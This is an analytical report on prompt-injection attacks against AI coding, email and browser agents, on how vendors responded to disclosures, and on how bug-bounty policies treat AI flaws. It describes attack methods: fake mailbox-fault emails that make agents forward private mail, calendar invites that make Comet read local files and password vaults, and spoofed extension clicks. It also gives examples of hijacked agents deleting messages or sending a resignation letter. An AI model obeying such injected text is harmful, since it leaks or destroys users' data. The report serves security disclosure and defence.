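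Rehberger had also sent Cognition recommendations. Some would have taken real work, such as adding an approval step outside the chat, where the model couldn't bypass it. Others would have taken little effort, such as telling customers not to connect Devin to a company network and warning them that an attacker might steal any secret they stored on its machine. Rehberger's December slides give repair dates for Claude Code, Copilot and Amazon Q, but none for Devin.

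### Windsurf: several reporters

One researcher's emails might go unanswered for an innocent reason, such as a lost message or a difficult week at the company. The record is fuller for Windsurf, another coding tool, because several people contacted its maker.

In Embrace The Red's *Windsurf MCP Integration*, Rehberger complained that Windsurf ran every tool connected through MCP without asking the user for approval and had no setting to require it. In his demonstration, a comment in a source file got Windsurf to copy a message from a private Slack channel to a public one. He wrote to the company on 30 May and got an acknowledgement within days, then heard nothing until he started publishing in August. Windsurf's chief executive then contacted him and said the company was working on fixes for the flaws he had reported.

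The security firm Tenable had reported a different flaw to Windsurf on 15 July. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025) shows that a prompt injection in a file's name could make Windsurf send project details to an outside web page. Windsurf answered Tenable's second message. On 18 August it said the bug was in its priority queue, and on 5 September it said it was still considering a solution and believed some protection already existed. The protection it meant was a prompt that asks whether the user trusts a folder's authors. Tenable objected that answering no turns the assistant off, and suggested that Windsurf require approval before opening a web page. Tenable got no reply to two reminders in October and published on 14 October, when the flaw was still not fixed.

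HiddenLayer (2025) reported on 1 August that text in a project's introductory file could make Windsurf find a secret key and send it to an outside address, even with automatic execution turned off. It followed up on 14 August, had still received no reply by 18 September and published its findings on 17 October.

Tenable and HiddenLayer both got data out because Windsurf would contact a web address without asking the user, and Rehberger wanted a way to make it ask. By mid-October, Windsurf had known about the general problem for four and a half months. Rehberger's posts got the chief executive's attention, which the private report hadn't, but Tenable was still waiting for a solution more than six weeks after the MCP post. PolicyLayer's page *Windsurf Zero-Click Prompt Injection to RCE (CVE-2026-30615)* describes a 2026 flaw that also needed no approval.

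Windsurf may have been bad at handling security reports in general, not just those about prompt injection. On 12 October, OX Security wrote to Windsurf and Cursor about the outdated browser software inside both editors, which had 94 known vulnerabilities. Cursor had replied by the time OX Security published, but Windsurf had not. Windsurf was also in upheaval because Cognition, which makes Devin, had agreed to buy it in July. Devin and Windsurf are therefore not two fully independent examples.

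### Why some flaws stayed open

Willison, who wrote halfway through the series, thought that fixing most of the remaining flaws would have made the products much less useful. This fits Devin, whose command line and open internet connection are a large part of what customers pay for. It also partly fits Windsurf, because constant approval requests are annoying and Rehberger admits that people learn to click through them, a habit he connects with a wider drift towards accepting risk.

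Cline, a coding agent with more than two million downloads, would display an image from any website, which an attacker could use to steal a private file. Amp had the same flaw, and Devin also loaded images from untrusted websites. A coding agent loses very little by blocking such images, and Sourcegraph fixed Amp quickly. Cline's developers were sent a report 16 days before Sourcegraph was, but according to Embrace The Red's *Cline*, nobody seemed to be reading reports sent through the project's private security page. After 35 days, someone opened a public issue complaining that reports were going unread. It was closed the same day, and the flaw remained unfixed. Rehberger published after 90 days but left out the core of the attack text.

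All these companies were selling to the same programmers that summer. Competition might explain why they gave their agents such wide permissions, but it can't by itself explain why Sourcegraph fixed a flaw that Cline left unfixed.

OpenAI rejected a report about Codex, its coding agent, for a different reason: it didn't consider the reported problem a flaw. Codex runs on OpenAI's servers, with internet access off by default. Customers who turned it on could limit it to a ready-made list of 71 domains, meant for downloading software components. One was azure.com, and anyone can rent a server from Microsoft with an address ending in that domain. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* describes using such a server to take control of Codex's machine. OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable" the day it arrived. Its documentation clearly warned about internet access,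 but it also invited feedback on the list, and a customer who chose a short list over full access had reason to think it was safer.

Anthropic had responded similarly to the hijacking of the Claude container. Rehberger's December slides show that he did report that attack, and that Anthropic closed the report as "informative" because its disclaimer already covered the risk.

Both companies did fix flaws that broke a protection they had promised. Claude Code was supposed to ask before running a dangerous command, and Anthropic rated the gap in its list of commands 7.1, or high severity. Operator was supposed to prevent data theft, and Rehberger's attack stopped working within weeks. Whether a reported problem counted as a flaw could therefore depend on whether the documentation warned about it, even when the attacker gained the same control of the machine.

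OpenAI left a flaw in ChatGPT's image filter open for months after it was reported. The filter let ChatGPT load images only from sites OpenAI considered safe, but one approved address belonged to a Microsoft storage service where anyone can open an account and read the access log. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* says that Rehberger reported this and other gaps in October 2024. By the following August, an attacker could also take past conversations, because OpenAI had since given ChatGPT access to them. Rehberger asked for updates several times in the month before publication and got none, though he could see that OpenAI was changing the filter. His December slides list the storage route as fixed.

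Google's case began even earlier, in February 2024, when Rehberger first told the company about hidden text. Because of a flaw in Google's Gemini models, Jules could read instructions written in invisible characters, so a programmer might ask it to work on an issue that looked harmless but contained hidden instructions. According to Rehberger's slides, Google still hadn't dealt with the problem in the models 22 months after his first report. Every company that built on Gemini had to filter the characters itself.

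### Sixty-three email agents

Rehberger tested well-known products, most of them from companies with paid staff. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested a larger set of more obscure programs. They searched the code-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face for programs that connect a language model to a mailbox, found 104 candidates and kept the 63 that worked with a test account. They also tested four frameworks (toolkits for building agents): LangChain, LlamaIndex, Griptape and aiwaves-cn/agents.

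Their attacker knows only the victim's email address and sends an email that imitates an automatic notice from the mail system. The notice reports a problem, for example that a fault is blocking the mailbox, and describes a maintenance step that supposedly clears it. The step is whatever the attacker wants, such as forwarding private messages to a "diagnostic" address. The agent carries it out in order to get on with the user's request, which the email doesn't tell it to abandon.

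The team first ran 480 trials on agents they built with the four frameworks, using six models and four goals, such as stealing or deleting messages. The attack succeeded in 353 trials, or 74 per cent. It succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 58 per cent, and most often against DeepSeek-V3.2, at 85 per cent. Cruder injections that simply gave the agent new orders succeeded in 5 to 8 per cent of trials, so a company that tested only those could easily think its agent was fairly safe. Without the false fault notice, the new attack's success rate fell to 23 per cent, which suggests that the attack worked because the agents treated an email as a reliable source on the state of the mailbox.

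To test the 63 applications, the researchers filled a mailbox with invented private data and sent the attack from a second account. They counted a success only when the private email arrived in that second account. They hijacked every application with every model, after 1.84 attempts on average. They repeated the attack until it worked, so this isn't a 100 per cent success rate per email, but a real attacker could also keep trying. The paper reports 870 tests on real applications, but 63 of them appear in both the series that varied the model and the series that varied the mail service, which leaves 807 different combinations.

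The researchers stopped the attack with a check that queries the mail service to confirm that the reported fault exists, then tests whether the proposed action makes sense for the user's task. None of 480 attacks succeeded against it. They designed the check against their own attack, so the result is weak evidence that it would stop other injections, but the companies that heard about the flaw didn't have to solve prompt injection to fix it.

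Wu and colleagues reported the results to 67 vendors, one for each framework and application. All four framework vendors acknowledged the risk, but only 18 of the 63 application vendors (29 per cent) did. The reports led to 16 CVEs. When the paper came out, the flaws that vendors had acknowledged or that had received CVEs were still unrepaired, and the other reports were under review or awaiting a fix. The number of CVEs is a poor measure of how many flaws vendors repair, since these flaws had CVEs but no repairs and Amazon had repaired others without assigning CVEs.

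These figures come from a revision of the paper that cites web pages accessed as late as 20 August 2026, so they describe the situation a year after Rehberger's series. The account of the disclosure omits when the vendors received the reports. The low response is less damning if most of them had a few weeks to respond than if they had a year.

The sample came from a search of code-sharing sites, which turns up many small projects. Some of the 45 makers who didn't acknowledge the risk may be volunteers with no one to read security mail, just as no one read Cline's security page. The four framework makers have more users and more to lose, and all of them replied. The study therefore can't show how the makers of the big commercial mail assistants would have responded, but it does show that the weakness was common well beyond a few famous products. Of the 63 applications, 57 acted on the mailbox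 without asking the user to confirm anything. The researchers withheld the vendors' identities and the CVE numbers to avoid helping attackers, so users can't look up whether their application is affected.

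## What company policies accept as a vulnerability, 2018 to 2026

A company can close a report within a day, as OpenAI did with Rehberger's report on Codex, if its staff only have to decide what kind of problem the report describes. They can reject anything outside the company's published scope before assessing how much harm it could do.

TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* describes how Rehberger, also known as Wunderwuzzi, used a prompt injection to make Claude read a user's private data, save it to a file and upload the file to his own Anthropic account. Claude's network access seemed restricted, but it could still reach Anthropic's file service, which accepted files of up to 30 megabytes. Anthropic first classified the report as a "model safety issue", not a security vulnerability, and told users to watch Claude and stop it if it used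 data unexpectedly. It later acknowledged that this kind of data theft was in scope.

Broad wording makes it easy to classify a prompt injection as out of scope. The unpaid reporting policy that Anthropic (2026) closed on 7 May excluded "content issues with model prompts and responses", and almost any prompt injection involves text that a model reads and responds to.

### The policies of 264 companies

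*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), from the University of Edinburgh, is the widest survey of these policies. Piao, Li and Woods took their sample from nine lists of AI products kept by Gartner, a market research firm, which gave them 264 companies after they merged duplicates. To find each company's policy, they searched bug bounty platforms, the web and the standard file where websites list a security contact, then checked the company's own site.

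Researchers found 168 policies, 48 of which mentioned AI. They divided the AI passages into 422 short units and sorted these by theme. To check the sorting, two researchers independently sorted the same 100 units. Their agreement, after allowing for chance, was 0.816 on a measure called Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect, so the themes were fairly clear.

The other 96 companies, or 36 per cent, had no public way to report a flaw, not even an email address. The 48 that mentioned AI make up 18 per cent of the sample. Piao and colleagues then sorted all 264 companies into three profiles:

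- **Proactive (46).** These companies explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively support such reports. Another 29 add AI products or flaws to their ordinary rules, and eight, including OpenAI and GitHub at the time, send AI issues to a separate channel that pays nothing.
- **Silent (115).** These companies accept security reports but have no rule of their own on AI.
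- **Restrictive (103).** These companies refuse AI reports or have no channel.

The label "restrictive" is misleading for most of the 103 companies it covers, because 96 of them are the companies with no channel for any report. Only the other seven explicitly refuse reports about AI. Together with the 46 proactive companies, they make 53 with a rule on AI, five more than the 48 counted elsewhere in the paper, so the profiles are approximate.

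Policies that didn't mention AI were much more common than policies that excluded AI vulnerabilities, and the omission didn't always mean that a company would reject a report. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, yet Cursor had fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run programs through its agent. But a researcher can't know in advance how a company will interpret such an omission.

Piao and colleagues also counted 140 cases in which a policy placed a kind of AI flaw in or out of scope. These are some of them:

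| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Missing or broken authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small. Prompt injection was in scope in ten of fourteen mentions (71 per cent), so the split would have been even if three decisions had gone the other way. The paper also gives two rates for harmful output (45 and 42 per cent) and two for hallucination (17 and 14 per cent). The counts support 45 per cent for harmful output and 14 per cent for hallucination.

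The pattern is still fairly clear at the extremes. Companies accepted every kind of report that described a familiar harm, such as a stranger reading a customer's data, and often rejected reports that described only the model's output. Piao and colleagues point out that stealing data is data theft whether the attacker uses SQL injection or prompt injection. A report of "prompt injection" may therefore be less likely to be accepted than a report that "a stranger can read your customers' files", even if both describe the same attack.

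The oldest AI rule in the study dates from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. Changes were rare until 2023, when seven companies revised their AI rules. At least twenty did so in 2024, and more than fifteen in 2025 up to August. The study also dates a prompt injection rule at Asana, which makes project management software, to 2020, giving March in one place and June in another. Both dates are hard to believe, because Willison didn't propose the term "prompt injection" until September 2022.

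### Reasons for refusing a report

Some policies explain their exclusions, and Piao and colleagues found five main reasons, each given by two to eight companies. All five make sense for some reports but work badly for others.

**Expected behaviour.** Seven companies excluded results that they considered normal for a language model. For example, Claude Code has a mode for accepting edits, in which it changes files without asking. In its bounty rules of 7 May 2026, Anthropic warns that other software on the machine may run the changed files, and says the user who turned the mode on is responsible for this. The user did choose the mode, but Anthropic's documentation describes it as approving edits and a fixed set of file commands, while other commands still need permission. A programmer could reasonably conclude that an injected command won't run unseen, although an injected edit to a file that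 other software runs could have the same effect. Anthropic also declined reports as expected behaviour between December 2025 and April 2026.

**No demonstrated impact.** Eight companies wanted evidence of harm. Google, for instance, rejected jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. That is a good reason when the user is attacking the chatbot. It is less useful for Thacker's example of the log-reading agent that ignores a break-in, where no data leaves the company through the agent and no account changes. A researcher would also have to stage the break-in to show the harm.

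Five companies excluded **results that a reviewer can't reliably repeat**. OpenAI requires an injection to work at least half the time. The attack that Wu and colleagues used on 63 email applications would barely qualify. It needed 1.84 attempts on average, which is a success rate of about 54 per cent if every attempt had the same chance. An attack with a 45 per cent success rate would not qualify, although an attacker who sent three emails would have a more than 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

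**Not patchable.** Only two companies, one of them OpenAI, excluded flaws because they could not be patched. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety issues because they were not "discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. In March 2026 it began paying for prompt injections that hijack its agents. It had stopped treating the lack of a cure for prompt injection as a reason to refuse every report, although there was still no cure. Its experience with Operator supports that change, because Rehberger's typing attack stopped working within weeks of his report. OpenAI will also consider flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

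Four companies cited low risk as a reason for excluding some reports. One of them, GitHub, accepted some risk in exchange for usability. Copilot's permission to write files without asking might have seemed like such a trade-off until outsiders showed that it allowed remote code execution. A company can only know that a risk is low if someone has tested it, and rejecting reports on the subject removes one source of tests.

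Google was sending reports of abuse risks to a separate reward programme, not refusing them. A March 2025 copy of that programme's rules, the *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, includes abuse risks in all the services covered by Google's main bounty. The rules use the phrase about abuse risks being "inherent to product features" to explain why Google would often rather add protections than disable a feature. The Edinburgh paper by Piao and colleagues, which takes its title from Google's explanation, instead cites the phrase as an argument for excluding harmful content.

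### Current rules for agents

The table gives the latest known rules of five companies. The rules for Microsoft and Cursor are those that Piao and colleagues studied, up to August 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* describes Google's programme. The two maximum payouts for OpenAI come from Quinn, on the news site Digit, and from Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A dash marks an unknown value.

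| Programme | Date of rules | Agent flaws covered | Proof required | Payment | Promised reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | 25 March 2026 | Hijacking by outside text, data theft, other harmful actions | Hijacking works at least half the time; plausible and material harm for other actions | Up to $7,500 | – |
| OpenAI, security | November 2026 | Security flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | – | Up to $30,000 for most critical flaws, $172,000 for exceptional ones with bonuses | – |
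| Anthropic | 7 May 2026 | Flaws in code and infrastructure | Working demonstration | $100 if the report only changes documentation; otherwise – | Acknowledgement in three business days |
| Google, AI | 6 October 2025 | Rogue actions, data theft, help with phishing, model theft | – | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | – |
| Microsoft | By August 2025 | AI flaws, with a separate severity table | – | – | – |
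| Cursor | By August 2025 | No rule on AI | – | – | – |

Google bases its payments mainly on what the attacker achieves. According to SecurityWeek, it pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 in a standard one. It pays up to $15,000 for theft of sensitive data in either. Researchers and reviewers therefore don't have to agree on whether the injection itself is a vulnerability. Google had reason to simplify its rules, since two of its managers admitted that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

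Classification matters more at OpenAI, where staff may move a report between the safety and security programmes. In March 2026 the safety programme paid at most $7,500 and the security programme at most $100,000. The November increase applied to the security programme and widened the gap. Most reports in either programme presumably earn far less than the maximum, but a report of a hijacked agent has a much lower limit if it is classed as a safety problem. At Google, a single panel checks each report against both the abuse and security reward tables and awards the higher amount.

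OpenAI's gap in rewards is unusual. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, and 20 of them paid the same for AI flaws as for other flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less. Microsoft revised its AI rules more often than any other company in the study, mostly to adjust how it evaluated and paid for reports.

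Anthropic's rules don't mention prompt injection by name. They exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and cover flaws in the company's code, so an injection that bypasses one of Claude Code's permission prompts should qualify. But Anthropic says it is already working on a broader fix for those prompts and will probably close new reports about them as duplicates. It also pays only once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. A reviewer who treats prompt injection as that cause could approve a single payment for two different data leaks, which is the mistake Thacker complained about.

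The $100 payment for documentation sets a price for answering a report with a warning, which both Anthropic and OpenAI had already done. If a researcher finds a dangerous behaviour, Anthropic may respond by describing it in the documentation, and the next person to report it will then be reporting documented behaviour. The warning helps users who read it but does not make the agent harder to attack.

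OpenAI and Anthropic also treat new products in opposite ways. For the first month after releasing a research preview or beta, Anthropic handles reports about it as "non-core", which presumably means a lower reward. OpenAI plans short campaigns that pay researchers extra to test newly launched features. Anthropic's rule would suit a company that wanted to release quickly and deal with flaws later. It could equally reflect how quickly early versions change, since a flaw found in the first week may be gone by the third. Either way, outsiders have less reason to test an Anthropic preview during its first month, when its flaws are least known.

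Promised reply times are of limited use to researchers. Piao and colleagues found a commitment on response or repair times in 65 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI and in 31 per cent of the others. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to make its "best efforts" after that. It sets no deadline for its own repairs, though it sets them for other software makers. It supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to reveal nothing until it gives written confirmation. Cognition had also promised a quick acknowledgement but did not answer Rehberger's later questions about Devin.

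### Too many reports

In 2026 several companies also limited how many reports they take in, because researchers and amateurs were using AI to produce them in bulk. In July, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after receiving a large number of these reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In August, Ticong (2026) reported in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* that Apple had limited the number of open reports, raising concerns that credible ones could be delayed.

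On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through the bounty for its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go. It said that automated submissions had risen sharply and that the "vast majority" were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The freeze doesn't cover Google's AI programme, and some reports can still go through other Google bounties. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

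This gives companies a reason for strict rules that has little to do with competition. Someone has to read every report, and requiring a working demonstration filters out many worthless ones with little effort. Anthropic reserves the right to close false or theoretical reports written by AI as "Not Applicable". But a busy reviewer may also reject a valid prompt injection because it fails on the first try.

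OpenAI responded in November by multiplying the basic reward for high-quality reports. It says a reliable demonstration helps its engineers isolate the bug and develop a fix. The change rewards careful researchers without excluding newcomers, but it does little for someone whose attack works one time in five.

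## Browser agents released with a known, unsolved risk, 2025 to 2026

While companies were still deciding which reports about agents to accept, they began putting agents into web browsers. OpenAI's Operator had used a browser on OpenAI's servers, where customers logged in to the accounts each task needed. Most of the newer agents work in a browser on the customer's own computer, where people often stay logged in to their email, their employer's systems and online shops.

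### Why a logged-in browser raises the stakes

Under a browser rule called the same-origin policy, a script on one site can't read another site's data, so a malicious page in one tab can't see the email open in the next. Borah (2026) points out in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* that this rule assumes a human decides what moves between sites. A browser agent takes over that decision. It can read a malicious page, follow the instructions in it, open the user's email and copy a message out. The same-origin policy doesn't block this, because no script has read another site's data.

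The attacker doesn't need a password either, because the agent acts in sessions the user has already opened. This means there is no unusual login for the email provider to detect. Anthropic gave two more reasons for concern in November 2025: any page, advertisement or embedded document can carry an injection, and a hijacked browser agent can do many things.

Some makers also gave their agents powers that web pages don't have. Bargury (2026) lists several in *PleaseFix*: Comet could open files on the user's computer, Gemini and Edge could reach services running on it, and Claude could run scripts on any website. Bargury calls these powers design choices, which means a maker could remove them without first solving prompt injection. Bargury's employer, Zenity, and Borah's, Akto, both sell security for agents.

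### Four releases

Perplexity, an AI search company, released its browser Comet on 9 July 2025 to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan and some people from a waiting list. It made Comet free for everyone on 2 October. Later that month, its security team published the company's fullest statement on prompt injection, writing that the problem "demands rethinking security from the ground up". By then Comet scanned pages for injections, reminded the model to stick to the user's request, asked for confirmation before sensitive actions and told users when it had blocked something.

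Anthropic started smaller. On 26 August 2025 it offered Claude for Chrome, a browser extension it later renamed Claude in Chrome, to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* said that "some vulnerabilities remain to be fixed" before a general release. Users could choose which sites Claude had access to, and Claude asked before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked financial sites, adult sites and sites with pirated content, and was testing classifiers to detect suspicious instructions. It also advised users to keep the agent away from legal and medical sites. It opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025 and to everyone on a paid plan by July 2026.

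OpenAI released its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, for Mac on 21 October 2025. Anyone could use the browser, but the agent was a preview for paying customers only. The next day Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". The agent couldn't download files, install extensions or reach other programs on the computer, and on sensitive sites such as banks it stopped unless the user was watching. Users could also run it logged out of their accounts. Running it logged out is probably the strongest of these protections, since a hijacked agent has no accounts to misuse, but it rules out tasks such as answering email.

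Google was the last of these companies to release a browser agent. It published its security design on 8 December 2025, and on 28 January 2026 it released the agent, called auto browse, to US subscribers on two paid plans. Google described prompt injection as the main new threat to all such browsers. Like its rivals' products, Chrome asks the user before making purchases or sending messages, but Google also added two less common safeguards. A second model compares each proposed action with the user's request and never sees the web page, so a malicious page can't give it instructions directly. Chrome also limits which sites the agent may read and which it may act on during a task, which restores some of the separation between sites that browser agents otherwise remove.

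### Anthropic's attack rates

Anthropic has published the longest series of figures on how often injections succeed against a browser agent. For the pilot, it ran 123 test cases from 29 attack scenarios, with Claude set to act without asking for approval. Attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them. Before the new safeguards, Claude followed one email's instruction to delete the user's messages for "mailbox hygiene". Anthropic didn't say how many times it ran each case, but it probably repeated some, because no whole number of successes out of 123 gives 11.2 per cent.

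The November test used an automated attacker that combined and adapted known techniques, making 100 attempts in each test environment. By August 2026, no attack in Anthropic's original test succeeded against its newest models, so Anthropic retired that test. In *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, it reported results on stronger attacks from professional testers.

| Published | Attempts | Model | Safeguards | Success rate |
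|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases; repeats not given | Not named | None | 23.6% |
| August 2025 | 123 cases; repeats not given | Not named | August 2025 | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | About 2,200 to 3,200 | Opus 4.5 | None | 8.0% |
| November 2025 | About 2,200 to 3,200 | Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 7.6% |
| November 2025 | About 2,200 to 3,200 | Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 1.4% |
| August 2026, harder test | Not given | Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
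| August 2026, harder test | Not given | Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.7% |
| August 2026, harder test | Not given | Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| August 2026, harder test | Not given | Fable 5 | August 2026 | 0.3% |
| August 2026, harder test | Not given | Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | August 2026 | 0% |

The models themselves have become much more resistant to attacks. Without added safeguards, about a fifth as many of the harder attacks succeeded against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.5.

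Anthropic's added safeguards have worked less well in later tests. The August 2025 safeguards halved the attack success rate in the test Anthropic published with them, but three months later they reduced it only from 8.0 to 7.6 per cent for Opus 4.5 and from 13.8 to 10.7 per cent for the older Sonnet 4. The November safeguards cut Opus 4.5's rate to 1.4 per cent, but against the harder attacks of 2026 they reduced it only from 17.6 to 16.7 per cent. The comparison is rough because Anthropic also changed its grading and the models' settings between tests. Still, the 1.4 per cent figure from November 2025 covered only the attacks Anthropic knew about at the time, and the 0 per cent figure from August 2026 has the same limitation.

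An attack success rate of zero is also weaker evidence when it comes from fewer attempts. If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and if none of 3,000 succeeds, it could be as high as about 0.1 per cent. Anthropic didn't say how many attempts it made. It did say it had checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios. Its safety guide for the extension gives a rate below 0.08 per cent for an earlier model, Opus 4.8, but Anthropic measured that rate with known attack techniques, so it isn't comparable with results from the harder test.

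### A hundred attempts, or a thousand

Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that a 1 per cent attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk". Sending an email or posting a comment costs almost nothing, so an attacker can try many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts | At least one success in 1,000 attempts |
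|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.08% | 8% | 55% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. Someone who sends the same email to the same agent 100 times may get the same refusal each time because the model detects that particular email, so the overall chance of success stays near 1 per cent. A company can also block the sender after the first few attempts. But an attacker who learns from each refusal and rewrites the text will do better than the formula predicts, as Rehberger did when he refined his page against Operator.

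A 1 per cent average may also hide large differences between tasks. The agent might resist every attack while shopping but fail half the time while sorting email, and an attacker who discovers this will attack only through email.

Whether attempts succeed independently matters less to an attacker who targets many people once each. If the outcomes are linked, the average number of successes stays the same, but the total is less predictable. An email that works on the current model might hijack hundreds of agents, while a slightly different one might hijack none.

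### Perplexity's partial fixes

Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported an attack on Comet on 25 July 2025, 16 days after its launch. Brave's researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent looked up the user's email address, requested a login code for the user's Perplexity account, read the code in the user's open Gmail and posted the address and the code in a reply to the comment. Each step used a site where the user was logged in, and the same-origin policy would have stopped an ordinary script from combining the steps.

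Perplexity made a first fix within two days, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. By 13 August the flaw seemed to be fixed, and Brave published on 20 August. Brave then tested again, found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and added a note to its post. Brave had a commercial interest in making Comet look unsafe, but it gave Perplexity a chance to repair the flaw before publishing, and it corrected its earlier statement that the fix appeared to work.

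On 27 August, the security firm LayerX reported that a link could carry hidden instructions for the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. If a user clicked the link, the agent could send out data from connected services, such as private email from Gmail. The agent encoded the data first, so Perplexity's check on outgoing data didn't recognise it. According to LayerX, Perplexity replied that it saw no security impact and marked the report "not applicable".

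Zenity reported the most serious of these attacks on 22 October 2025. An attacker sends a calendar invitation with hidden instructions, and when the user asks Comet to deal with it, the agent opens files on the user's computer and sends their contents to the attacker's website. If the password manager 1Password is unlocked in the browser, the attacker can take over the whole vault. Zenity's research team, Zenity Labs, says Perplexity rated the flaw critical and worked with the team on a block in Comet's code to stop the agent from opening local files.

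The first version of this block came out on 23 January 2026, 93 days after the report. Four days later, Zenity got past it by writing the file's address in another form. VPNCentral's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser* dates the second patch to 11 February, and Zenity confirmed on 13 February that its original attack no longer worked. Zenity (2026) announced the findings on 3 March under the name PleaseFix, its term for a family of such flaws in several browsers. Zenity has since described a second way past the block, which used a different ending on the address.

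A block in the program's code was the right kind of repair because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. But Perplexity seems to have used a list of forbidden addresses, and such lists tend to have gaps. Letting the agent open only ordinary web addresses would probably have stopped both bypasses. The damage can also spread beyond the browser's maker. 1Password published its own advisory in January and added stricter settings, although the agent that misused its extension belonged to Perplexity.

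In December 2025, OpenAI described an attack on Atlas by an automated attacker it had trained. The attacker planted an email in a test mailbox, and when the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI retrained the agent's model against the new attacks. Within days of Atlas's launch, the security firm NeuralTrust had already demonstrated a simpler weakness. Atlas uses one bar for both web addresses and requests to the agent, and it could mistake a malformed address containing instructions for the user's own request.

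### Claude for Chrome and other extensions

In 2026, researchers found several flaws in the extension's own code that let someone else give Claude orders in the user's name. Anthropic's success rates don't cover these flaws, because they cover only text that Claude reads while it works.

Anthropic quickly fixed one flaw in its Claude Chrome extension. The extension trusted every web address ending in claude.ai, and one of those addresses hosted another company's faulty component for telling humans from bots. Any website could use the component to send Claude a prompt. Koi, the security firm that found the flaw and named it ShadowPrompt, reported it on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. Anthropic shipped a fix on 15 January 2026, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*.

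LayerX found that any other browser extension could command Claude by running a script on the claude.ai page. It named the flaw ClaudeBleed and reported it to Anthropic on 27 April 2026. LayerX quotes Anthropic as replying the next day that the report was a duplicate and that a coming fix would remove the faulty code. The version of 6 May kept that code and added approval requests instead. LayerX bypassed them by switching Claude's extension to the mode in which Claude acts without asking.

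Anthropic then changed the extension so that other programs could no longer send Claude any text, and could only start one of nine fixed tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. The extension started a task when the user clicked a certain button on claude.ai, but it didn't check whether the click came from a person or a script, even though the browser records this. Manifold, another security firm, reported this flaw on 21 May, along with a second one that let the extension's side panel start without permission checks if its address contained a certain setting.

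According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic acknowledged both reports the next day and then closed them. It said the fake clicks fell under the ClaudeBleed report, which "remains open pending a complete fix". It closed the second report as informative because only the extension itself could use that setting, for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. But before 9 June, Anthropic had marked the internal report that was supposed to cover the complete fix as resolved. Both pieces of code were unchanged on 7 July, eight versions after the one Manifold had tested. By 14 July, Anthropic had not responded publicly or issued an advisory, and neither flaw had a CVE.

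Part of Anthropic's position is reasonable. An attacker needs a malicious extension in the victim's browser, and in the default mode the user still has to approve the task. Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 in that mode and 9.6 for users who had turned approvals off. Attackers also couldn't exploit the second flaw from outside at the time. Closing duplicates is normal too, since a company needs only one open report per problem. It's harder to see why Anthropic didn't ship the click check in the meantime. According to TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'*, Manifold's researcher, Ax Sharma, believed the check needed only one more line of code. Anthropic may have preferred to wait for a complete redesign, but users who had turned approvals off had no protection during that time.

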